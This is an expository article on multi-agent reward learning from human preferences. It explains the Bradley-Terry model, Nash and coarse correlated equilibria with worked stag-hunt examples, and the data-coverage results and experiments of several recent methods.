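# Learning rewards from human preferences when several agents interact

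## What changes when reward learning involves several agents

Reward learning from human preferences is a method for training an AI system when nobody can write down a numerical objective for it. People pick the better of two recorded behaviours, or of two answers to the same question. Engineers fit a numerical score to many such choices and train the system to score highly. Most people in the field call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have applied it to robots and video games, and AI companies use it to shape the behaviour of large language models.

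Reward learning usually assumes one learner acting alone and one reasonably consistent source of judgements. Many systems break one or both assumptions. Warehouse robots share a floor, software agents negotiate for different owners, people who rate a chatbot's answers disagree with each other, and some methods train a model against a copy of itself. In all these cases, the result of one party's choice depends on what another party chooses. Game theory studies such situations, and most of the guarantees of reward learning need restating in its terms.

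### Reward learning with one agent

A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two recorded behaviours or answers is better than the other, and a *labeler* is the person or program that supplies it. A recorded behaviour, or *trajectory*, is a sequence of situations and actions, written $\tau$. The labeler's choices are assumed to reflect a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The sum of those numbers along a trajectory is its return, $R(\tau)$. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, even though nobody observes $R$.

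The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, links the hidden returns to the visible choices. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal returns give even odds. A difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. The model thus allows for a labeler who makes mistakes, mostly on close calls.

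With $N$ comparisons in hand, engineers choose the parameters $\psi$ of a *reward model* $R_\psi$, usually a neural network, that make the observed choices most probable:

$$\max_\psi \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(R_\psi(\tau_1^k)-R_\psi(\tau_2^k)\big),$$

with $\tau_1^k$ the winner of comparison $k$. They then train a policy $\pi$ to maximise the expected value of $R_\psi(\tau)$. For language models they usually subtract a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training.

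In many applications, the policy repeatedly produces new behaviour, labelers compare some of it, and engineers refit the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that even a lone learner then trains in a changing environment, because its reward keeps changing. They also note that engineers fit the reward model to rank recordings but use it to train a policy, and a model that ranks recordings well can still lead to a poor policy.

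Comparisons also leave the absolute level of returns undetermined. They depend on the reward only through differences, as *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) stresses, so adding 10 to every return would not change any answer. This is harmless for a single learner, because the best policy stays the same.

### The stag hunt, and games in general

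Two hunters must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell below lists the first hunter's reward and then the second's.

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt is the smallest game that shows most of what goes wrong when single-agent methods meet several agents. (Versions differ in the numbers. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, pays the lone stag hunter 1 instead of 0.)

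A *Markov game* extends this setting to many steps. It has $m$ agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all agents see the state $s$ and act at the same time, producing a joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$. Agent $i$ then receives its own reward $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on $s$ and $\mathbf{a}$. With $m=1$ this is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. The stag hunt is a Markov game with one state and one step. In a *zero-sum* game between two players, one player's gain is the other's loss. A *general-sum* game has no such restriction, so the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict.

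A *joint policy* $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)$ gives one policy to each agent. The value $V_i^{\pi}$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward when every agent follows $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. A *best response* for agent $i$ is a policy that maximizes its expected total reward while $\pi_{-i}$ stays fixed, and $V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ is that maximum. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

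How far a joint policy falls short of this is its *Nash gap*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add up the gains available from deviating alone:

$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\Big].$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Some papers take the largest single gain instead of the sum.

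In the stag hunt, a hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the partner does. A hunter who chooses stag earns 4 if the partner also chooses stag and 0 otherwise. Neither hunter gains by switching alone from (Stag, Stag) or (Hare, Hare), so both are equilibria. At (Stag, Hare), the first hunter could gain 3 by switching and the second could gain 1, so the Nash gap, the sum of these gains, is 4.

The hunters can also reach an equilibrium by randomising. If the partner chooses Stag with probability $p$, a hunter expects a reward of $4p$ from Stag and 3 from Hare, so the hunter is indifferent when $p=3/4$. When both hunters choose Stag with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They bring down a stag together nine times in sixteen, but each still expects a reward of only 3, the same as from always hunting hare, because a hunter who chooses Stag alone gets nothing.

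Players sometimes have to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so any predictable choice loses. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. But finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for one-shot games, as *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) notes. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Researchers therefore often aim for something weaker than a Nash equilibrium.

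### Two relaxations of Nash equilibrium

Suppose the agents can see a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss, and coordinate on it. Their behaviour is then a distribution $\mu$ over joint actions rather than a set of independent policies. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no agent gains by abandoning it in advance for a fixed policy of its own:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\,\mu_{-i}} \le V_i^{\mu}\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i',$$

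where the other agents keep following their part of $\mu$. Hunters who toss a coin and both go for the stag on heads, and both for the hare on tails, expect 3.5 each. Committing beforehand to Hare would yield 3, and committing to Stag would yield 2, so the arrangement holds.

Less coordinated arrangements can also be stable. Suppose both hunters go for the stag 60% of the time, both take hares 20% of the time, and each of the two possible mismatches happens 10% of the time, so that one hunter gets nothing on one day in five. Each hunter expects $0.6\times4+0.3\times3=3.3$, which is more than either would get by always making the same choice while the other kept to the arrangement.

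The definition can even allow instructions that an agent would gain by disobeying. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a mediator in rock-paper-scissors always tells both players to make the same move. Every round is a draw, and neither player can do better by committing to one move beforehand. But a player told to play Rock knows that the opponent will also play Rock, and so should play Paper. The stricter *correlated equilibrium* rules this out by requiring that no agent can gain by deviating after seeing its instructions.

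The weaker target is easier to compute. For a one-shot game with its payoffs written out, a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. Ordinary learning also leads to such equilibria. An agent's *regret* is the amount it would have gained by playing the best single action throughout, and if every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These advantages only partly extend to Markov games. Garrido-Merchán reports that the problem stays PPAD-hard, even for two players taking turns, if the policies must stay the same at every time step. The learning methods with the strongest guarantees return policies that vary over time and need a shared random signal while the agents act, which a deployed system may not have.

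A *quantal response equilibrium* relaxes a different assumption, that agents always pick the best action. Each agent favours better actions but gives every action some probability. In the common logit form,

$$\pi_i(a_i)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\lambda\,u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})\big),$$

where $u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})$ is the expected reward of action $a_i$ against the others' current policies and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the agent maximises. At $\lambda=0$ play is uniformly random. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the solutions approach Nash equilibria. Economists introduced the idea to describe human error, and *EvoQRE* (2026) uses it to model drivers in simulated traffic. The same formula describes learning agents that receive a bonus for keeping their behaviour random, a common device in reinforcement learning.

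Noise can change which outcomes are possible. In the stag hunt, the condition becomes $p=\sigma(\lambda(4p-3))$. At $\lambda=1$ it has one solution, in which each hunter goes for the stag about 6% of the time. Both hunters avoid the stag because it is a poor choice when a partner errs frequently. At $\lambda=5$ there are three solutions, in which each hunter goes for the stag almost never, about 83% of the time, or about 99% of the time. An engineer who trains agents with a large randomness bonus can therefore eliminate the better outcome even when the reward is correct.

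### What comparisons reveal about a game

To learn a game's rewards from preferences, Zhang and colleagues give each agent its own Bradley-Terry model. A labeler, or a separate one for each agent, states which of two joint trajectories is better *for agent $i$*, and the probability of each answer depends on the difference in agent $i$'s total reward. The same two trajectories can therefore produce quite different answers for different agents. For example, both hunters might go for the stag on one day, and the first hunter might defect to the hare on another. The first hunter gets 4 from the joint hunt and 3 from defecting, so a labeler judging for that hunter prefers the joint hunt with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The second hunter gets 4 from the joint hunt and 0 when the first defects, so the probability is $\sigma(4)$, or 98%.

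The undetermined constant remains harmless because every equilibrium definition above subtracts one value of an agent from another value of the same agent, so the constant cancels. Scale can matter, however. When a labeler answers erratically, the choices are closer to even odds and the fitted rewards are closer together. Stretching or shrinking one agent's rewards doesn't change its best responses, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. It does change the Nash gap and the sum of the agents' rewards, because both add quantities that are now in different units. Adding or trading off rewards across agents therefore requires first justifying a common scale.

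A stricter limit applies when comparisons reveal only which option is better, not by how much. This happens when a labeler always picks the better option, or errs equally often on close calls and obvious ones. Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, analysed this case for games with continuous action sets, where each comparison varies one player's action and holds the others fixed. Such data determine every best response, and therefore every Nash equilibrium in which players do not randomise, but not regret or the coarse correlated equilibria.

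In the stag hunt, for example, lowering the reward for a joint hunt from 4 to 3.1 leaves every comparison of this kind unchanged, because joining a partner at the stag still beats defecting. But the sloppy arrangement described earlier now gives each hunter an expected reward of $0.6\times3.1+0.3\times3=2.76$, less than the 3 from always taking hares, so it is no longer an equilibrium. The randomising equilibrium also moves, from $p=0.75$ to about $0.97$. Barakat proved that, when the action sets are closed and bounded, the only coarse correlated equilibria valid under every set of numbers consistent with the ordering are mixtures of non-randomising Nash equilibria. An engineer who aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium therefore depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption about errors in a way that an engineer who looks for a non-randomising Nash equilibrium does not.

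### Three ways in which several agents enter

"Multi-agent" covers three situations in this literature, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

When several agents act, each has its own policy and perhaps its own reward, as in the stag hunt. Their behavior is also harder to judge. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) argues that comparing recordings of whole teams becomes impractical as teams grow and diversify. Comparing individual agents with each other may be meaningless if they see different things and do different jobs. The choice of recordings matters too, since Zhang and colleagues proved that data covering only the equilibrium itself are not enough to learn it. Two further difficulties are that there can be several equilibria and that every agent's surroundings contain other learners.

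*Several people judge.* There may be only one model, with the conflict among the labelers. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of users who disagree over whether an answer on a controversial topic should prioritise being direct or avoiding harm and stereotypes. Pooling their comparisons hides the disagreement without resolving it. Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. A single Bradley-Terry model fits a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, the same as for one labeler who picks A 60% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward alone always gives answer A. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the best policy still gives A about 98% of the time.

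Engineers can instead combine separate rewards with an explicit welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum, but Cai and colleagues caution that how these methods behave depends strongly on which function the designer picks. Some people may also gain by misreporting their preferences once they know that their answers influence the model.

*One policy trains by playing against another.* There may be one model and one population of labelers, with the game existing only inside the training procedure. The best-known example is Nash learning from human feedback, a method from 2024 that *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) summarises. Engineers skip the reward and fit a model of the preference itself, $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for the prompt $x$. Two policies then compete, each trying to produce the answer that people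 would prefer. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the target is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

The two win rates add up to one, so interests are strictly opposed, and the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any alternative. This approach is more general than using a scalar reward, which forces preferences into a single ranking, because a group's preferences need not form one. The drawback is that the opponent changes during training. As Cai and colleagues describe, many of the convergence proofs concern the average of all the policies produced during training, while engineers would like to release the last one. However, all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so the stag hunt's problem of good and bad equilibria does not arise.

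All three can occur in one project. For example, owners with opposed interests might rate two negotiating agents that train by bargaining with copies of themselves.

### Why the single-agent guarantees fail

A Markov decision process may have many optimal policies, but they all earn the same expected return, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. As a result, small errors in the reward model cause only small losses. Suppose the estimated return of every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return. The policy that looks best may be overrated by up to $\varepsilon$, and the truly best policy may be underrated by up to $\varepsilon$, so choosing the wrong one loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Better data reduce $\varepsilon$, and with it the possible loss.

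Part of this argument carries over. If the estimated value of every joint policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for each agent, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game no agent can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ in true value by deviating, and the Nash gap is at most $2m\varepsilon$. The conclusion about returns does not carry over. If the hunters have a perfect reward model, so that $\varepsilon = 0$, the Nash gap is zero both at (Stag, Stag), which is worth 4 to each hunter, and at (Hare, Hare), which is worth 3. More comparisons cannot close that difference, because the reward model is already correct and the mistake is to treat "find an equilibrium" as a complete objective.

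The hunters agree on which equilibrium is better, but in another standard game, two people want to spend the evening together and prefer different venues. Garrido-Merchán works out the game's three equilibria, in which one player earns 2, 1 and 2/3, and the other earns 1, 2 and 2/3, respectively. Knowing that training converged to a Nash equilibrium is therefore not enough to judge performance, and in this game the players would disagree about which outcome counts as success. Even when the equilibrium is unique, its payoffs can be poor. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1 at equilibrium, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. A joint policy with a small Nash gap is only approximately an equilibrium, and its payoffs can be far from those of every exact equilibrium.

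Single-agent theory also assumes that an action's value depends only on the environment. This holds when the other agents keep their policies fixed, because agent $i$ then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The optimal policies of that process are exactly the agent's best responses, and single-agent algorithms work as intended. When the others are also learning, the rewards and transitions that agent $i$ faces change during training. A hunter whose partner chooses Stag 80% of the time expects 3.2 from Stag and should choose it. If the partner's rate falls to 70%, Stag is worth 2.8 and the hunter should switch to Hare, even though neither hunter's reward function has changed. That switch gives the partner more reason to choose Stag less often.

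When all agents have the same reward, their interests no longer conflict, but they still have to coordinate. A central controller that chooses every agent's action can treat the team as one large agent and recover the single-agent guarantees, but agents that choose separately cannot. One shared-reward game in Garrido-Merchán's monograph has equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, and independent learners that start by exploring at random settle on the one worth 4.

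These failures suggest an order for the work. Developers first collect comparisons of joint behaviour, including behaviour that departs from the outcome they want. They infer a reward for each agent, or a preference model where no reward fits, and may use observed play as well as comparisons. They protect the data from labelers who gain by distorting it and from other corruption. Then they choose which equilibrium to aim for, since the data do not determine it, and train the agents while each agent's environment keeps changing. Last, they test the agents with partners and opponents not seen in training, because a high training return depends on all the agents and may reflect a weak opponent. In one of Garrido-Merchán's worked examples, a player earns 6.71 against a fixed opponent in a game where the most a player can guarantee is 4.74.

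## Collecting comparisons of joint behaviour

Before fitting rewards, engineers have to decide what to ask each labeler and which recordings to show. A poor decision mostly wastes labels with one learner, but with several agents the data can lack the information needed to tell whether a joint policy is an equilibrium. Collecting more data of the same kind will not supply that information.

### Judging the team as a whole

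In the design that needs the least labeling, a labeler watches two recordings of the whole team and picks the better one. Each pair requires only one answer, and for a cooperative team that answer is about the joint result, which is what matters. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues used this design in *Decoding Global Preferences*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to work out how much each agent and each moment contributed to the labeler's choice.

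Working out how much each agent contributed to the team's result is called *credit assignment*. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is hard with an example of three agents. A labeler prefers the first recording of the team, although the third agent performed better in the second. If training makes every agent behave more as it did in the preferred recording, the third agent gets worse.

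Many comparisons together can still reveal some of the credit, provided that different agents do well in different recordings. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, extract it without fitting a separate reward model. They learn a team value function $Q(s,\mathbf a)$, the expected total reward from taking joint action $\mathbf a$ now and acting well afterwards, and build it as a weighted sum of one value function per agent:

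$$Q(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_i w_i\,q_i(s_i,a_i)+b,\qquad r(s,\mathbf a)=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, $V(s')$ is the team's value in the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The second equation gives the reward implied by any estimate of the values, so the Bradley-Terry model can fit the values directly to team-level comparisons. Each agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving most weight to those that turned out better for the team than $V$ predicted.

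Bui and colleagues tested this on 19 tasks from StarCraft, a combat game in which each agent controls one unit. Their reported win rates average 35% for O-MAPL and 24% for the usual two stages of fitting a reward and then training on it. A version that weighted all agents equally won 32% of the time, so the learned weights account for only about 3 of the 11 percentage points gained. Treating the verdict on the team as a verdict on each agent's own behaviour gave a 23% win rate, below the 26% from imitating the preferred recordings.

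The labels behind those figures came from a crude rule that marks whichever recording comes from the better dataset as preferred. O-MAPL had a higher win rate in 18 of the 19 tasks when the labels came from the language model GPT-4o instead. Neither set of labels came from people, and Bui and colleagues note that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for multi-agent learning. They also limit the method to cooperative tasks.

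Judgments of the team as a whole can hide exactly what makes a game competitive. Raising the reward for taking a hare while the partner waits for the stag from 3 to 5 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since each hunter then does better with the hare whatever the other does. But a labeler who always picks the recording with the higher total reward ranks the outcomes the same way in both games: the joint hunt first (8), then two hares (6), then a mismatch (3 in the stag hunt, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma). Even with all four outcomes on record, a learner cannot determine from these answers whether the joint hunt is stable.

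### Comparing agents with each other

A labeler can also compare teammates within one recording and judge which contributed more. *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) adds such comparisons to the usual ones between trajectories and collects both from a language model. This addresses credit assignment directly and provides frequent feedback in tasks where the environment seldom gives a reward. Kang and colleagues report large gains over their baselines in StarCraft.

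The number of labels grows quickly, however. Kou and colleagues calculate that ranking the actions of $N$ agents at each of $T$ steps takes $2T\binom{N}{2}$ labels for one pair of recordings, or 4,500 labels for ten agents and fifty steps. The language model also needs a detailed written description of every environment, and agents with different jobs, such as a scout and a medic, may not be comparable.

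Kou and colleagues reduce the labelling effort by comparing each agent only with itself. Besides giving the team verdict, a labeler says whether each agent did better in the first recording or the second, so ten agents need ten extra labels. From these answers they fit a score for each agent's behaviour in each recording and turn the scores into weights that add up to one. Training pulls agents towards the preferred recording, with the most weight on the best performers. In the rejected recording the weights are reversed, so training pushes hardest away from the behaviour of the worst performers and only weakly away from that of an agent that played well on a losing team. Without this reversal, the return on one StarCraft map fell from 9.46 to 6.82.

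On 19 of the 24 datasets that deliberately mixed good and bad teammates, the method's average return was higher than that of a standard algorithm trained on the true reward, though several of the margins were smaller than the variation between runs. The labels were unusually clean because a script assigned them according to whether a stronger or a weaker policy had controlled each unit. A person would have to infer that from watching the game, and a strong unit can look bad when its teammates are very weak.

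Other researchers assign credit at different points in the process. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) collect feedback about individual boats in an unmanned swarm. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares whole trajectories but derives two training signals from the comparisons, one for a central network that evaluates the team and one for each agent's policy.

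### A judge for each agent

The remaining design gives each agent its own judge. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* develops it into a method called MAGPIE. Each judge watches two short excerpts of the joint behaviour and chooses the one in which their assigned agent contributed more to the team's goal. A shift supervisor, for example, can make this choice for one station without understanding the whole factory, and no judge has to compare agents that do different jobs.

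Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act in the environment, and the system stores what they do.
2. At regular intervals (every 500 iterations in the experiments), the system draws 300 pairs of excerpts for each agent and asks that agent's judge to compare them.
3. Each agent's reward model $\hat r_i$ is refitted to its own judge's answers with the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The system adds the models into one team reward, $\hat r=\sum_i \hat r_i$, rescores all stored experience with it, and trains the agents to maximise it.

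MAGPIE uses QMIX for the last step, a standard algorithm that learns a value function for each agent and combines these functions so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises.

Adding the rewards causes trouble if a judge likes behaviour that hurts everyone else. The loss for each reward model therefore includes a penalty:

$$\mathcal L_i=\mathcal L_i^{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(0,\;\hat R(\sigma^-)-\hat R(\sigma^+)\big)\Big].$$

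The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a penalty, where $\sigma^+$ is the excerpt that judge $i$ preferred, $\sigma^-$ is the other one, and $\hat R$ is the estimated return summed over *all* agents. The penalty is zero unless $\hat R$ is lower for the preferred excerpt than for the other, in which case it pushes the reward models towards agreement. The experiments used a small weight, $\lambda=0.02$.

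Four theorems support the method. The first concerns an idealised procedure that changes one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. It keeps a change whenever that agent's judge prefers the result. Each accepted change raises the team's return, and there are finitely many policies, so the procedure must stop. When it stops, no single change helps, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. A later section discusses whether it is a good one. The proof assumes infinitely long recordings. A corollary allows finite ones, but they must still be 528 steps long when rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and judges can detect a difference of 1 in return, whereas the excerpts in the experiments had between 3 and 20 steps.

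The second theorem covers what MAGPIE actually does. With perfectly fitted reward models, any joint policy that maximises their sum is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every agent receives the true team reward. The third states that enough comparisons recover each judge's reward up to shifting and stretching, provided the comparisons cover all the relevant situations and joint actions. According to the fourth, if each fitted reward is within $\varepsilon_r$ of its target at every step, no agent can gain more than

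$$\varepsilon=\frac{2n\,\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by deviating, where $n$ is the number of agents. For three agents and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $600\,\varepsilon_r$, so a reward error of 0.001 per step allows a gain of up to 0.6.

The theorems assume that a judge prefers a change in an agent's policy exactly when it raises the team's return, and that whatever the agent gains from the change exceeds what the others lose. If the team reward is the sum of the hunters' rewards, the stag hunt meets both assumptions as long as the hunters do not randomise, and maximising that sum leads to the joint hunt. The prisoner's dilemma breaks both. A hunter who defects gains 1 and the partner loses 4, so a judge who cares only about that hunter approves of a change that lowers the total from 8 to 5. MAGPIE would still train both hunters to go for the stag. That would suit a single owner of both hunters,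 but two rival owners would each want to retrain their own. The theorems therefore cover teams whose members do different work towards a common goal, and they do not guarantee an equilibrium when the agents serve competing interests.

The fourth theorem assumes that all the fitted rewards share one scale, which fails when some judges answer more erratically than others. For the couple who prefer different venues, the two good outcomes give them rewards of 2 and 1, or 1 and 2, so both sum to 3. Doubling one person's fitted rewards raises the sum to 5 at the venue that person prefers and 4 at the other, so training would always lead to that person's venue.

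In the experiments, MAGPIE came close to QMIX trained on the true reward. Three of the tasks came from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds. MAGPIE closely matched the true-reward baseline on a task in which a stationary speaker who knows the destination must guide a listener there. It learned slightly more slowly on Spread, in which agents must cover several landmarks without colliding, but the results there remained comparable with teams of three to six agents. MAGPIE also performed similarly to the baseline in a simulated phone factory, where three agents set the speeds of successive stations and must avoid overfilling the next station's buffer. Removing the penalty from the loss made little difference, apart from some instability late in training.

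Two features of the tests make MAGPIE look better than the evidence warrants. First, it beat methods based on whole-team verdicts, but those methods received a random label whenever the individual judges disagreed. The random labels were meant to imitate an overwhelmed human, but a person who can see that the factory shipped more phones does not answer at random. Second, the judges were scripts that computed a score for each agent and compared the scores. In the factory, the first station's script already penalised overflow at the second. Writing those scores is much the same work as writing a reward. The experiments therefore show that a learner can recover and combine hand-written role rewards from comparisons. They did not test whether human judges find the narrower question easier or would weigh harm to teammates correctly.

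### Which behaviour to show

MAGPIE's third theorem assumes that the comparisons cover everything relevant. How much is relevant depends on the goal, and Zhang and colleagues asked how little will do if the goal is a Nash equilibrium and the data are already fixed. Data *cover* a joint policy if they contain enough examples of every situation and joint action that the policy would produce. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels:

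- *Single-policy coverage* means that the data cover one Nash equilibrium, $\pi^*$.
- *Unilateral coverage* means that they cover $\pi^*$ and also every joint policy $(\pi_i',\pi^*_{-i})$ in which a single agent $i$ does something else while the others keep to $\pi^*$.
- *Uniform coverage* means that they cover every joint policy.

For a single learner, data that covers the best policy is enough in theory, provided the learner avoids actions for which it has no data. Zhang and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, with several agents, data that covers only the equilibrium is not enough to find even an approximate one. Their proof uses two small games that produce the same data but have different equilibria. Any algorithm must return the same answer for both games, so it is wrong about at least one.

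Comparisons of joint behaviour can fail to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the data compare (Stag, Stag) only with (Hare, Hare). Judging for either hunter, a Bradley-Terry labeler prefers (Stag, Stag) 73% of the time, whether a lone defector would earn 3, as in the stag hunt, or 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A million such comparisons would estimate the 73% very precisely but give no information about the payoff from defecting, although (Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium when that payoff is 3 and not when it is 5.

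The missing recording is (Hare, Stag), in which the first hunter defects. When labelers judge which outcome is better for that hunter, they prefer this recording to the joint hunt in 27% of comparisons if the reward for defecting is 3, and in 73% if it is 5. A few dozen answers are enough to distinguish the two cases. Learning the second hunter's reward requires the corresponding comparison between (Stag, Hare) and the joint hunt. The archive must contain both recordings, and labelers must compare each with the joint hunt, directly or through a chain of other comparisons, because Bradley-Terry data reveal only differences in reward.

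Zhang and colleagues' second theorem is the encouraging one: unilateral coverage is sufficient to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium. To see why, consider a learner that scores every joint policy by the largest Nash gap it might have, given the data:

$$\widehat G(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-\underline V_i^{\pi}\Big].$$

The bar above marks the highest value consistent with the data, and the bar below marks the lowest. The learner returns the policy with the smallest $\widehat G$. Unilateral coverage is enough to estimate both terms accurately for $\pi^*$, since they involve only $\pi^*$ and one agent's departures from it, so $\widehat G(\pi^*)$ is close to zero. The returned policy's $\widehat G$ is no larger, and its true Nash gap is at most its $\widehat G$, so that gap is also close to zero, even if the learner knows almost nothing about what happens when two agents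 deviate together.

Unilateral coverage can require far less data than uniform coverage. In a one-shot game with $m$ agents and $k$ actions each, an equilibrium without randomising is a single joint action. Unilateral coverage adds the $m(k-1)$ joint actions in which one agent deviates, while uniform coverage requires all $k^m$. With ten agents and five actions each, covering only the equilibrium requires 1 joint action, unilateral coverage requires 41, and uniform coverage requires 9,765,625. In the stag hunt, unilateral coverage of the joint hunt includes three of the four outcomes, all but (Hare, Hare).

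Unilateral coverage does not ensure a *good* equilibrium. Data built around (Hare, Hare) and its two single deviations also satisfy the condition, and the cautious learner would then return the worse outcome. Engineers also cannot check the condition before they train, because nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance. They can work towards it in rounds by training a joint policy, recording what happens when each agent in turn departs from it, collecting comparisons and training again. MAGPIE's regular requests for comparisons provide part of this, but they sample whatever the agents happen to be doing, and nothing ensures that one agent deviates while the others keep to the joint policy.

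### What mixed data did in practice

Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with four mixtures of recordings, ranging from expert teams only to a diverse mixture of strong and weak play. The clearest result came from Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen and must coordinate to deliver dishes. With 960 recorded trajectories, agents that learned from the most diverse mixture had an average return of 238.89. The average fell to 221.80 and then 35.26 as the mixtures became less diverse, and was only 3.36 with expert teams alone.

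The pattern was less clear in the other tasks. In Spread, the choice of mixture hardly mattered. In Tag, where a group of agents chases a prey, the quality of the expert play mattered more than variety. Variety probably helps when success depends on close coordination, because the reward model then has to recognise many kinds of failure. A limited labelling budget still has to include enough competent play for the model to learn to recognise success.

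One of the two practical techniques used with the data smooths the learned reward over time. Each comparison covers entire trajectories, so a reward model can fit it by assigning all the reward to a single moment, which makes the policy hard to train. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise squared differences between the rewards predicted for neighbouring steps. In their ablation, agents in Tag and Overcooked did no worse without the smoothing, perhaps because some rewards do arrive suddenly, as when a cook delivers a dish. The strength of the smoothing is best tuned for each task.

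The second technique, pessimism, subtracts a penalty during training for behaviour that is rare in the data, so that the agents do not pursue rewards the model predicts without evidence. Zhang and colleagues credit it with more stable and effective training. In a game, though, the penalty can hide a profitable deviation. If no recording shows a hunter defecting, the penalty makes defection look unattractive, and (Stag, Stag) looks like an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma. The scoring rule above avoids this because it is pessimistic about the proposed policy but *optimistic* about deviations from it, whereas the penalty applies the same pessimism to both.

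The experiments support the theorems less than the Overcooked numbers suggest. The labels were simulated. The prey in Tag followed a fixed policy, so the pursuers faced no adapting opponent and the task was in effect cooperative. The training algorithm, value decomposition networks, maximises the sum of the agents' values, which suits a team with one goal. The experiments report returns, whereas the theorems concern Nash gaps. The experiments are good evidence that varied data can help a cooperative team perform, but they do not test whether unilateral coverage leads to equilibrium in a general-sum game. In a separate test with larger teams, the method failed at seven agents.

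### How poor coverage shows

One warning sign is a reward model that barely distinguishes between recordings. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward collapsed when the data contained only expert play. This is expected because comparing recordings of similar quality produces nearly random answers, which a nearly constant reward fits well. Adding a few recordings of failures might help, but adding more expert recordings would not.

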